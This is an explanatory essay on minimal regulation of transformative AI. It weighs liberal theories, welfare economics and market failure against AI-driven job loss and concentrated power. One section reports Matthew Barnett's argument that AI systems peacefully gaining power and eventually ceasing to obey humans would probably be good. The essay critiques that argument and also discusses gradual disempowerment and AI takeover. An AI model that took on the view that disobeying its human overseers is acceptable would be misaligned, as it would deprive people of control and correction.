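# Minimal regulation of transformative AI: liberal principles and market failure

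## What minimal regulation, liberalism and market failure mean

Minimal regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means relying on general law, with few or no rules specific to AI. General law includes property, contract and criminal law, as well as tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation. Advocates usually defend the policy on the liberal principle that people should be free to build, trade and experiment unless someone can show good reason to stop them. The usual reply, from economics, is that markets serve people well only under certain conditions, and a government may be able to do better where those conditions fail. AI changes this old dispute because the liberal arguments for markets were developed in economies where nearly everyone had work to sell, and AI may come to do most work better and more cheaply than people do.

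Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Winter and Bullock (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for such systems, and see a real possibility that they will arrive within ten years. Because the definition depends on a system's effects, nobody can apply it on the day a system is released, so policymakers use proxies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), has the National Security Agency identify "covered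 frontier models" by their cyber capabilities. A model that was cheap to train could put half a country's accountants out of work and still fall below both thresholds.

### A scale of regulation

Proposals for governing AI run from leaving the law alone to outright prohibition, in roughly six steps.

1. **No AI-specific law.** Courts and police apply to AI the rules that they apply to everything else, and legislators add nothing. Some politicians have also tried to stop others from adding anything. A proposal of 2025 would have barred US states from making AI laws for ten years, until the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.
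2. **General law and liability.** Legislators still do not tell anyone how to build AI, but they make sure that victims can sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists two bills that would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.
3. **Disclosure duties.** A developer must publish or report certain things and may otherwise build what it likes. California and New York require the developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Colorado came to this step from above: in May 2026 it replaced its AI Act of 2024 with a law built around notices, and the privacy group EPIC complained that many safety and testing requirements had gone, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.
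4. **Audits.** An outsider checks what the developer does and claims. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits along with incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which goes well past auditing.
5. **Licensing.** The developer needs permission first, as a drug company does from the US Food and Drug Administration.
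6. **Bans.** Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and to pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator is at work.

Leaving AI to existing law is minimal regulation on any reading, and so is relying on liability. Disclosure is a borderline case, because a duty to publish a safety policy is a rule specific to AI. But minimal regulation can include a few such rules, and a developer under this duty still decides what to build and sell, so a regime with a short list of disclosure duties can count as minimal. Once an outside auditor can delay a product or an official can refuse its release, the regime no longer rests on general law and is no longer minimal.

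A country's written laws can be a poor guide to where it stands on this scale. Trump's order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and one clause states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which cut off public access to them. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses models in practice, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Both organisations are policy advocates, and the Center is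 plainly hostile to this administration. Still, after seeing a competitor's models withdrawn from the public, a developer has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

Congress has not settled the matter. In late November 2026, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she might go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor.

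The scale measures how much a rule demands, not whom it binds. A legislature can regulate a use of AI, such as screening job applicants, or the underlying model, or the company. Use-based rules appeal to supporters of minimal regulation because, advocates say, they leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead aim rules for frontier AI at the large developers.

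### Libertarians, classical liberals and democratic-market liberals

Liberals of every kind hold that whoever restricts a person's freedom must justify it, and many follow John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which coercion is justified only to prevent harm to others. Libertarians accept the fewest justifications. They think the state may protect people against force, theft and fraud, but should do little else. Classical liberals also want the state mainly to protect persons, property and contract, but they let it supply a few public goods, such as national defence. Democratic-market liberals want markets to run most of the economy, and want an elected government to correct market failures and redistribute income when markets leave it too unequal.

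Winter and Bullock use Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute in Washington, as their example of the hands-off view. Thierer champions "permissionless innovation", the idea that innovators should not need prior approval, and in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he calls the opposite approach "mother, may I". Thierer (2025), in his testimony to a congressional hearing, *AI at a Crossroads*, contrasted an American habit of trying first with a European habit of regulating first, and argued that every state already has general laws that can address real harms from AI. He would have Congress override state rules on frontier models but let a federal standards centre oversee those models' safety, and he allows that Congress might consider transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

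Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, jokes that "classical liberal" is mostly a label grown-up libertarians use to distinguish themselves from adolescent ones. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including laws on algorithmic discrimination and pricing and any tax meant to protect jobs. His one exception is catastrophic misuse, such as a devastating cyberattack on hospitals or power plants carried out with the help of an advanced model. For such cases, he wants private institutions to stand between the state and the AI companies, partly because he fears that national-security agencies will otherwise take control of the technology. Ball now works for OpenAI as head of strategic futures, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), so he has a professional stake in the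 rules he discusses. His exception is still interesting because he reaches it from premises he shares with people who want no AI law at all.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib hold the democratic-market view. In *Liberalism Forever*, they defend "free markets, governed democratically to fix market failures", and argue that the standard reasons for markets and democracy will mostly still hold after transformative AI, though institutions may need radical updating. Their position does not commit them to a particular step on the scale. They cite with approval the break-up of Standard Oil, taxes on pollution and large transfers to the poor, all of which go far beyond what Thierer or Ball would welcome as a general programme.

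Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well because they needed human work and thought. If AI does both better, voting and consumer choice may have less effect on these institutions, and people could lose influence gradually, without a sudden takeover by machines. This concern bears on all three kinds of liberalism, since liberals who rely on markets and those who rely on elections would face the same problem.

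### The two welfare theorems

The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics formalize the economic case for markets. Both concern Pareto efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The first theorem is that a competitive market in equilibrium, where buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the going prices, is Pareto efficient. The second is that a market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if the state first redistributes what people own and then lets them trade.

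Both theorems hold only under certain conditions. Competition must be strong enough that no buyer or seller can set prices alone. Markets must be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price, including insurance and future delivery. Buyers and sellers must have good information about what they are trading, and their deals must not have unpriced effects on outsiders.

A short argument for the first theorem makes it clear why the conditions matter. Suppose that trading has finished, and someone proposes to share out the same goods differently so that one person, call her Ann, is better off and nobody is worse off. At market prices Ann's new bundle must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least what they have, since otherwise they could have afforded something they liked better. Add up all the bundles,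 and the proposal costs more than the whole stock of goods is worth at those prices. That is impossible, because the proposal only moves the same goods around. So no such proposal exists. (With production in the picture the argument needs one more step: competing firms already choose the output worth most at market prices.)

Without these conditions, the argument can fail. If Ann could not tell what she was buying, it no longer follows that "she would have bought it already". If some of what she wants has no price, she may have had no way to buy it, however much she would have paid. If smoke from her neighbour's stove makes her ill, her welfare depends on more than her own purchases, and a ban on smoky stoves might help her more than it harms him. And if one firm sets the price, its customers pay more than an extra unit costs to make, and some trades that would have helped both sides never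 happen.

The second theorem needs a further, more technical condition, which roughly rules out large economies of scale, where the cost per unit keeps falling as output grows. Thierer himself told Congress that AI systems have strong economies of scale and network effects. This may be a good reason for one national market, as he argued, but it also puts AI outside the textbook conditions under which markets and redistribution together can achieve any efficient outcome.

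An efficient outcome can also be extremely unequal. If one man owns all the bread in a town and wants every loaf, leaving it all with him is Pareto efficient, since giving a loaf to a hungry neighbour would make him worse off. Goldstein and Salib accept this point. They say an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so taxing the rich to pay the poor can raise total welfare even where the market was already efficient. They also argue that a superintelligent planner could not improve, even in principle, on markets plus lump-sum transfers, except perhaps by reaching the same result at lower cost. A lump-sum transfer is one whose size nobody can change by working or investing differently. Real governments tax wages, profits and sales, and people respond to those taxes, so redistribution usually reduces efficiency. The claim about the planner is therefore weaker when redistribution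 relies on ordinary taxes.

### Market failure and government failure

A market failure occurs when some other arrangement could make everyone concerned better off than voluntary exchange does. The most common kinds correspond closely to the conditions of the theorems.

Market power is the ability of a seller or buyer to set prices. The only petrol station on a long desert road, for example, can charge far more than its costs. Some drivers who would have paid enough to cover the cost of the fuel stay at home, and nobody, including the station's owner, benefits from that lost trade. But the extra money that the other drivers pay is a transfer from them to the owner.

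An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people outside the deal and has no price. Goldstein and Salib give the example of driving, where each car on the road adds to the risk of a crash for everyone nearby. A new café that takes half the customers of the café next door also harms its neighbour, but only through the market, and the customers gain from the better offer. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and it is consistent with the first welfare theorem. The distinction matters a great deal for AI, because a fall in someone's wage caused by a cheaper machine is also a pecuniary externality.

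A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can easily be excluded. The political theorist Jacob Levy, writing in Boston Review, gives clean air as an example. Private sellers supply too little of such goods because few people will pay for what they can have free. Levy distinguishes public goods from necessities. Bread is a necessity but not a public good, because a baker can refuse it to anyone who doesn't pay. People who lack bread usually lack money, so they need income support rather than public bakeries. Levy also points out that technology can change what kind of good something is. Electronic tolls, for example, made it easy to charge for roads.

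An information failure occurs when one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot check. For example, the seller of a used car knows its faults, but buyers cannot see them, so they offer only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, and sales that would have benefited both sides do not happen.

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up with a result they like less than one they could reach together. When people in the front row at a concert stand up to see better, the row behind must stand too, until everyone is standing with no better view than before. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. The audience could in principle agree to sit, but a thousand strangers cannot easily negotiate. Economists call the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it transaction costs.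 These costs also hinder private remedies for externalities. No one can make a deal with people not yet born, who cannot bid for anything today, and Goldstein and Salib count the resulting neglect of the distant future as a separate market failure.

Government failure occurs when state action makes things worse through ignorance, bad incentives or abuse. As an example of ignorance, Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US attempt to anticipate the future of home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Bad incentives can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration with secret control over model releases could abuse it by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other.

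A market failure is a reason to consider state intervention, but it does not show that intervention would be better. If a monopoly wastes a million dollars a year and the agency to restrain it would waste two million, the monopoly is the better choice. The comparison can also favour the agency, so both advocates and opponents of minimal regulation have to weigh the failures of firms against those of regulators, rather than list only one or the other.

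AI is likely to strengthen some of the conditions for good markets and good government and weaken others. Goldstein and Salib expect it to make verifying quality, detecting fraud and monitoring contracts cheaper, which would ease information failures and lower transaction costs. But economies of scale could weaken competition, and the catastrophes that worry Ball would be externalities larger than any company could pay for. Kulveit and colleagues raise a concern that falls largely outside these conditions, because neither welfare theorem requires that a person's work be worth anything. A market could meet every condition while labour, the one asset that most people own, lost most of its value. Those people would then depend on redistribution, and so on a state that still had reason to listen to them.

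## Liberal rights and the harm of being outcompeted

A person can lose her income and her political influence to AI without anyone robbing, deceiving or threatening her. Her employer replaces her with a cheaper AI system, her landlord finds a tenant who will pay more, and politicians listen more to the people who own the machines. If each of these decisions is lawful, liberals who allow coercion only to prevent harm or protect rights have to decide whether she has a legitimate complaint. John Stuart Mill and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick give her very little grounds for one, while the philosophers John Rawls and Philip Pettit give her more, because they care about who ends up with power as well as how they got it.

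### Losing a fair competition

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) limits his harm principle by arguing that damage to other people's interests can justify interference but does not always do so. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, he writes, gains from other people's loss and wasted effort, yet society gives the losers no legal or moral right to be protected from that kind of suffering. Society interferes only when the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

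Under this rule, an accountant who loses her clients to a cheaper AI service is like the candidate who came second in the examination. She has a complaint only if the provider lied about the service's error rate.

Mill defends open competition as "better for the general interest of mankind", a claim about consequences that could be false of some competitions. In his examples the losers are few, they benefit as patients or citizens when the best candidates win, and they can try again elsewhere. People who expect to win some contests and lose others over a lifetime have good reason to accept open competition in advance, but someone who will lose all of them to AI lacks that reason. If nearly everyone is in that position, the losers' interest is almost the same as the general interest of mankind.

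Competition could still serve the general interest. If the accountant's dividends or benefits buy more than her salary did, she is better off on balance despite losing her profession. Whether this happens depends on who owns the AI and who receives the income from it, so Mill's conclusion about examinations doesn't automatically apply to AI. Even if lawful competition left most people worse off, the accountant would not gain a right against the firm that replaced her. But society would lose its reason not to intervene, and could tax, restrict or compensate as the general interest required.

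The firm cannot appeal to the harm principle either. Mill calls trade "a social act", which society is in principle entitled to control, and he defends free trade on different grounds from individual liberty. He argues that free producers supply cheaper and better goods, and that restrictions on them are wrong only because they don't achieve their intended results. So an AI company that objects to safety rules for its products may have a good economic argument, but Mill's principle of liberty does not settle the matter in its favour. Mill objects more strongly to laws that make a product hard or impossible to get, such as the Maine Law, which banned the sale of alcohol, because they restrict the buyer's liberty. A ban on advanced AI would likewise restrict the liberty of people who want to use it.

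### Imposing risks on other people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick starts from rights, which he pictures as a boundary around each person's body and property. In his view, an act that merely leaves other people worse off does not cross this boundary, so it is not a candidate for prohibition. This holds whether a cheaper competitor displaces one worker or a hundred million.

Nozick finds risky acts harder to deal with. He first asks why society shouldn't permit any boundary crossing as long as the person responsible pays full compensation. Part of his answer is that people would be afraid. A man who slips outside someone's house, breaks his arm and wins $2,000 in damages may seem lucky to his acquaintances. But a man who learns that a stranger may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it spends the month in dread. Others who are never attacked feel the same dread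 but get no compensation. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they were sure of compensation.

Most risks are too small to frighten anyone, and Nozick saw no principled way for a natural-rights theory to decide which of these violate rights. One possible rule is that an action violates a person's rights if the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, reaches a certain threshold. Nozick's tradition holds that stealing a penny violates rights, so the threshold could not be higher than a penny. If a drive to the shops has a one-in-a-million chance of doing a pedestrian a million dollars' worth of injury, the expected harm is one dollar, a hundred times the limit, so nobody could drive. Nozick also noticed that many actions, each too safe to worry about, can be dangerous together. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, but choosing which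 to allow seems to require a central authority, which a theory that begins without a state does not have.

Nozick thinks that when society forbids a risky activity, it must sometimes compensate the people it restricts. Someone with epilepsy who is banned from driving loses something that nearly everyone else relies on, so the people the ban makes safer should compensate them for the disadvantage. A manufacturer banned from using an especially dangerous process is owed no compensation, provided it has other profitable ways to operate. An AI developer that had to withhold its most dangerous model but could sell safer ones would be in the same position as the manufacturer.

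Mill accepted some precautions too. He would let the law require sellers of poison to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, since this barely inconveniences honest buyers. He rejected a general requirement for a doctor's certificate, which would make the poison expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get. Such rules address crime and accidents, so they don't protect a worker who is simply outcompeted. Nozick's theory of risk doesn't protect her either, because losing a job to a rival is not a boundary crossing, however likely it is.

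### Buying up land and energy

She has a better case if AI-run firms buy things she needs to live, because Nozick puts a condition on ownership itself. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that a person comes to own an unowned thing by working on it, as long as "enough and as good" remains for others.

Nozick explains that a strict reading of this proviso would make permanent property impossible. Suppose Zoe finds no land left to claim. Yan, who took the last plot, worsened her position, so his claim was invalid. But then Xavier, who took the plot before Yan's, had left Yan with nothing he could rightfully claim, so Xavier's claim was invalid too. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, back to the first. Nozick therefore adopts a weaker version. An appropriation may take away other people's chance to become owners, but it must not leave them worse off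 because they can no longer use what they once used freely. Someone whose appropriation would do this may still go ahead if he compensates them.

The condition also limits what owners do later. A person may not claim the only water hole in a desert, or buy up all the water holes, and then charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies if every other hole dries up through no fault of his. But Nozick explicitly excludes the harm that a seller suffers from a new competitor. He also thinks that a researcher who makes a life-saving drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. By the same reasoning, an AI company could keep its best model to itself as long as others could still get chips and electricity. The condition would more plausibly limit the owners of land and energy, which are more like the water holes.

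Suppose forty AI-run firms buy farmland for solar panels and data centres. Each pays the market price, breaks no law and owns at most two per cent of the country's land. Rents and food prices rise until people without wages cannot afford to eat.

Nozick thought that cases like this would almost never happen, because the more of a scarce thing someone buys, the more the rest costs. Rising prices do make it hard for one buyer to corner a market, but in this example they shut poor people out even if nobody corners it. Nozick's limit would cover firms that acted together, but it is less clear what he could say about firms that bought separately, since no single purchase does much damage. This looks like his problem of many small risks, for which he had no solution without a central authority.

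The result also depends on the baseline against which "worse off" is measured. Nozick compares a person's situation with a world in which nobody had made anything private property, and he admits that the baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. A woman who starves beside a solar farm is below even this low standard, since in the unowned world she could have grown food there. A woman with a small flat and a subsistence allowance is probably above it, however rich the firms become. If the right comparison were a world in which everyone held an equal share of the land, she could claim much more. In *Nozick on Appropriation*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen calls original appropriation a crux of Nozick's theory, because full ownership brings almost unlimited rights to sell and bequeath. Any flaw in the first claim to a field passes to an AI firm that buys it.

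A libertarian who accepts the proviso could therefore support making the owners of land and energy pay for a guaranteed minimum while opposing every AI-specific law, because the payment follows from a limit on property rights. Nozick believed that free markets would not breach the proviso, but he called this an empirical and historical claim, so new evidence can count against it. He listed as one benefit of private property that unpopular people could always look for a different employer, but they would lose that benefit if no employer needed people.

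The theory supports no claim to more than the minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society should force people only to respect negative rights, which are rights against interference.

### Equal political influence

Rawls would object to some outcomes in which everyone's material needs are met. In his theory all citizens have the same basic liberties, but a liberty can be worth more to one person than to another. Two citizens may both have the right to stand for parliament, but the one who can pay for staff and advertising will get more use out of it. Rawls tolerates such differences for most liberties, but he insists on the "fair value" of the political liberties, such as voting and holding office. This means that citizens with similar talents and motivation should have roughly equal chances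 of influencing policy and reaching office, whatever their wealth. One reason is that people compete for political influence. Seats and public attention are limited, so those with greater means can crowd out everyone else.

If lawful sales and investments leave a small group with nearly all the wealth, and wealth buys influence, the political liberties lose their fair value. That loss can justify intervention where Mill's rule does not, because it can occur even if no one in the group has done anything wrong.

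William Edmundson, in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020), identifies this requirement as the reason Rawls rejects welfare-state capitalism, in which a few people own most productive property and the state guarantees everyone else a decent minimum. Edmundson adds that Rawls never clearly set out his argument for fair value, and reconstructs it from two separate strands. Under a popular plan for a world without jobs, companies would develop and own AI, and the state would tax them and send everybody a monthly payment. This is a form of welfare-state capitalism, so a follower of Rawls would have to reject it or show that the owners could not turn their wealth into political power. A classical liberal might reasonably reply that strict limits on political spending would solve the problem with much less interference in property.

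Fair value also has a gap when applied to AI, because it compares citizens with one another. If AI systems came to make nearly all political decisions, citizens might all have an equal but negligible chance of influencing policy. A rule about equal shares of influence doesn't rule this out, though Rawls surely didn't mean to approve of it, since political liberties are worth having only if citizens govern themselves. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could reduce everyone's influence at once.

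### Living at someone else's mercy

Pettit's theory of freedom deals more directly with dependence. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, he says that one agent dominates another if he has power over him and in particular can interfere "on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, without answering to anyone or considering the interests of the people affected. Pettit's example, which Prospect's *Just freedom* retells, is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing and never interferes with her choices, but Pettit concludes that she is not free because Torvald could interfere.

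A worker who loses her job to a cheaper system is not dominated by that alone, since no one in a market with many buyers and sellers has the power to interfere with her at will. She becomes dominated when losing the job leaves her dependent on someone in particular. An AI company might, for example, support a town's former workers with generous monthly gifts that it can stop whenever it likes. Under Mill's rule, nobody has done anything that the state should prevent. For Pettit, the workers are dominated from the first payment, as Nora is, so the state already has a reason to act.

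A legal right to an income would help, because the workers could enforce it in court. Pettit argues that freedom requires some form of social insurance. Princeton Alumni Weekly quotes him as saying that people without it are "left exposed, to be blown about by others". He also wants officials to limit the influence of money in politics, which matters here because an income from the state gives little security if the companies that pay for it can get the law repealed.

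Tom Palmer, replying to Pettit in Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn't the Same as Goodness* (2010), argues that a liberal tradition already identifies liberty with freedom from the arbitrary will of others. On that view, a libertarian can share Pettit's concern but prefer different remedies, such as secure property and a choice of suppliers. Those remedies work less well for people who have neither property nor anything to sell.

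Simpson (2017) raises a more damaging objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. The people can be free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, but that power would also let them dominate any individual, so somebody always dominates. This matters for AI because a government strong enough to control the largest AI companies could also do great harm to an ordinary citizen. Simpson's argument counts against the hope of abolishing domination, but not against the more modest aim of reducing it. Given that aim, a company with unchecked power and a government that takes over the company are both bad outcomes.

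### Violent and lawful loss of control

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks that critics of AI conflate two very different ways humans could lose power. In violent disempowerment, AI systems seize control by force, which he considers morally bad. In peaceful disempowerment, they gain legal rights, take jobs, trade and gradually take control because people willingly let them. He thinks this would probably be good, or at least neutral.

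Barnett once described a future in which AI does almost all the work, people retire and keep only nominal titles of power, and AI systems eventually stop obeying them. In 2023 he called that outcome very bad. When a critic later reminded him of this, he said he had chosen his words poorly and should have distinguished the violent case from the peaceful one. He welcomes the peaceful case because faster progress in medicine could save billions of lives, trade between people and AI systems can benefit both, and AI systems may be conscious, in which case he sees no impartial reason to put human values first.

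His position fits well with Mill on competition and Nozick on rights, since he judges a transfer of power mainly by how it came about. He is right that losing a dominant position is not in itself an injustice. Landed aristocrats lost power to industrialists, and few liberals think the law should have protected them. But the analogy is weakened by the fact that many other people gained when the aristocrats lost. If humanity as a whole lost its place, the comparable gains would go to AI systems, so the argument depends heavily on whether AI systems' interests count.

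One critic asked Barnett about a case in which AI systems lawfully buy agricultural land until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution and death would be bad, whoever caused them, but thought this outcome unlikely. He argued that the AI economy would be so rich that people could live on dividends, asset sales, government benefits, family support, charity and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human. An economy that rich could support everyone cheaply, but its wealth alone wouldn't give anyone a reason to do so. Dividends go only to people who own shares, and benefits depend on a government that keeps paying them.

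Philosophers also disagree about what would count as losing power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Barnett could use this distinction to argue that people might live alongside very powerful AI systems and still control what matters most to them, as citizens of a small country can govern themselves beside a large one.

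His argument depends heavily on the word "willingly". Mill would not let a person sell himself into slavery, even by free choice. He says we normally respect people's choices because choosing something is evidence that they find it desirable or at least bearable. After the sale, the fact that the slave stays is no such evidence, because he can no longer leave. People who hand decisions to AI one at a time are not selling themselves into slavery, and most of these choices may be sensible. But if the choices together leave people unable to take the decisions back, their earlier consent is much weaker evidence that they are content. Mill's reasoning would then support keeping some way to reverse the handover, such as a legal power to dismiss an AI system from public office, without forbidding people to use one.

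### When a hands-off policy is acceptable

The four theories lead to different conclusions about a lawful future in which AI-run firms do nearly all the work, a few shareholders own those firms, and everyone else lives comfortably on a state payment funded by taxes on the firms.

A libertarian who follows Nozick can accept a hands-off policy towards AI here, and might complain that the taxes are too high. He requires only that people can get food, shelter and energy at least as well as they could if nobody owned natural resources. If purchases of land or energy pushed people below that level, he would have to support compensation.

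A classical liberal who follows Mill can accept the policy as long as competition benefits most people. Payments that let people live comfortably are good evidence that it does, although he should want to know whether people could still change the arrangement if it began to harm them. If most people were becoming poorer, he could support taxes or restrictions without giving up any principle.

Many democratic-market liberals could not accept this future as it stands. A follower of Rawls would want many more people to own shares in the firms, or strict limits on the influence of wealth in politics. Pettit would want the payment to be a legal right that neither the shareholders nor an official could cancel at will.

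These demands need not lead to much regulation of AI itself. A country could have inheritance taxes, limits on political donations and a statutory basic income while leaving AI developers free to build what they like. So Rawls and Pettit can accept few AI-specific rules if strong general laws on wealth and elections are already in force when the work disappears. Waiting to pass those laws is risky, because once a small group holds most of the power, it can block them. Even Nozick's condition matters only if courts will enforce it against the country's richest owners.

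## Dispersed knowledge, trial and error, and the cost of delay

Mill defended free trade because he thought it worked better than state control, and a liberal can defend minimal regulation of AI on the same grounds. On this view, regulators know too little to steer a new technology well, firms and users learn by trying things, and courts can deal with the resulting harms. Meanwhile, every year of caution deprives people of benefits. This is a good argument about most technologies, but it is weaker when a single mistake could be permanent.

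### What a regulator cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because they cannot gather the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is local and soon out of date. A haulier, for example, knows which of his lorries will come back half empty on Thursday. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and plumbers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

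As Goldstein and Salib stress in their account of Hayek, people often cannot put what they know into words. They reveal it when they choose among products at different prices. In 1968 Hayek went further, arguing that some of this information does not exist until people trade. A woman who has never used an AI tutor has no settled view of what one is worth to her until somebody offers her one for twenty dollars a month, so a questionnaire could not discover her view beforehand.

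In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to lawmakers. He says a legislature cannot gather the local, changing information it would need to fine-tune rules for AI, so it has to guess where the technology is going and write that guess into law.

Some rules require less knowledge than that. A planner has to decide what each factory should make, but a highway authority can set a speed limit without knowing where anyone is driving. Hayek's argument is strong against a law that tells hospitals which diagnostic software to use, but weak against one that forbids developers to leave a dangerous model on an unsecured server. Safety tests fall somewhere in between, because developers know most about what to test for. They may also withhold this knowledge. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop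 a technology, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

### Permission by default

If officials know this little, they can easily ban something useful by mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) therefore recommend permissionless innovation, which means allowing inventions by default and dealing with problems later, if they arise, unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

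They contrast this policy with the precautionary principle, which they describe as limiting or banning a technology in advance for fear of the worst case. Supporters of the principle usually claim something more modest. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

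The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence. Suppose nobody knows whether AI companions harm teenagers. Permissionless innovation lets companies sell them until someone demonstrates harm, while a strict precautionary rule bans sales until the companies demonstrate safety. But the strict rule is hard to justify by its own standard, because banning a product can also be risky, such as when it keeps a useful medicine off the market.

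Thierer and colleagues take the light American regulation of the internet in the 1990s as their model. Dickinson would have courts deal with harms as they arise, under general law. A judge who rules on a chatbot's bad advice has a real injury and evidence from both sides to consider, while a legislature that acts early has to imagine the injury. Later judges can also narrow or extend the ruling. Dickinson sees a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, from the printing press through comic books to ChatGPT. He also warns of "ossification", in which changing a rule becomes so burdensome that agencies leave outdated rules in place.

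In their 2017 paper, Thierer and his co-authors expected most AI of the next few decades to remain highly specialised, like a share-trading program that cannot plan a route through traffic. Within ten years, companies were selling single models that could write software, draft contracts and discuss a medical scan. Rules written in 2017 for specialised AI would soon have been outdated, which supports the paper's case for humility about prediction. But a hands-off policy also depends on a forecast, that problems will develop slowly enough for people to deal with them later.

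### What a year's delay costs

Delay harms people who are hard to identify, since a patient who dies in March seldom learns that a cure would have arrived in February without the delay. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a scenario in which AI cuts the annual death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In a country of 100 million people, each year without that AI would mean half a million more deaths.

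Delaying AI also means losing economic growth. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual American growth up to 2040. In a $30 trillion economy, the low figure is worth $180 billion in the first year.

Both figures depend on optimistic assumptions about what AI will do. They also measure the loss from going without the technology, and few regulations have so drastic an effect. For example, a requirement to publish a safety policy might take a developer's lawyers two weeks without delaying any cure.

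### Marx's failed forecast

*Liberalism Forever*, which Goldstein and Salib published in August 2026, makes the broadest case for trusting existing institutions. It identifies the conditions behind each standard argument for markets and democracy, asks whether transformative AI would break them, and concludes that the arguments mostly survive. It finds that several become stronger, but concedes that one becomes weaker, because pooling the judgements of millions of voters adds less if AI makes everybody's predictions accurate. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Goldstein and Salib, reports that they treat the adequacy of liberal institutions as a "null hypothesis". In practice this puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that those institutions will fail.

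Goldstein and Salib's main historical example is Karl Marx. He correctly saw that industrial capitalism was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth and power, and he projected those trends forward to a crisis. Yet wages in the industrial democracies rose far above their level in his day, and elected governments built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib say Marx went wrong because he did not allow for how liberal societies would respond. Nobody in his time could have imagined that coal miners' successors would include ultrasound technicians. People who now extrapolate from job losses to disaster may be making the same mistake.

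The example is a useful warning against extrapolating current trends, but a single precedent is weak evidence, and this one differs from AI in an important way. Miners' grandchildren found new jobs because hospitals and offices needed people. Workers could also strike, and employers and governments had to take notice because they depended on workers' labour. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, new jobs will be harder to find and strikes will put less pressure on employers and governments.

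The history also does little to support minimal regulation, because the responses that proved Marx wrong included factory laws, trade unions and taxes on the rich. Goldstein and Salib would accept this, since they credit democratic government with the welfare state. The adjustment took generations. Britain could run dangerous factories for decades and then make them safer because the early mistakes, though terrible for workers, left the country able to change course.

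### Could an AI plan the economy?

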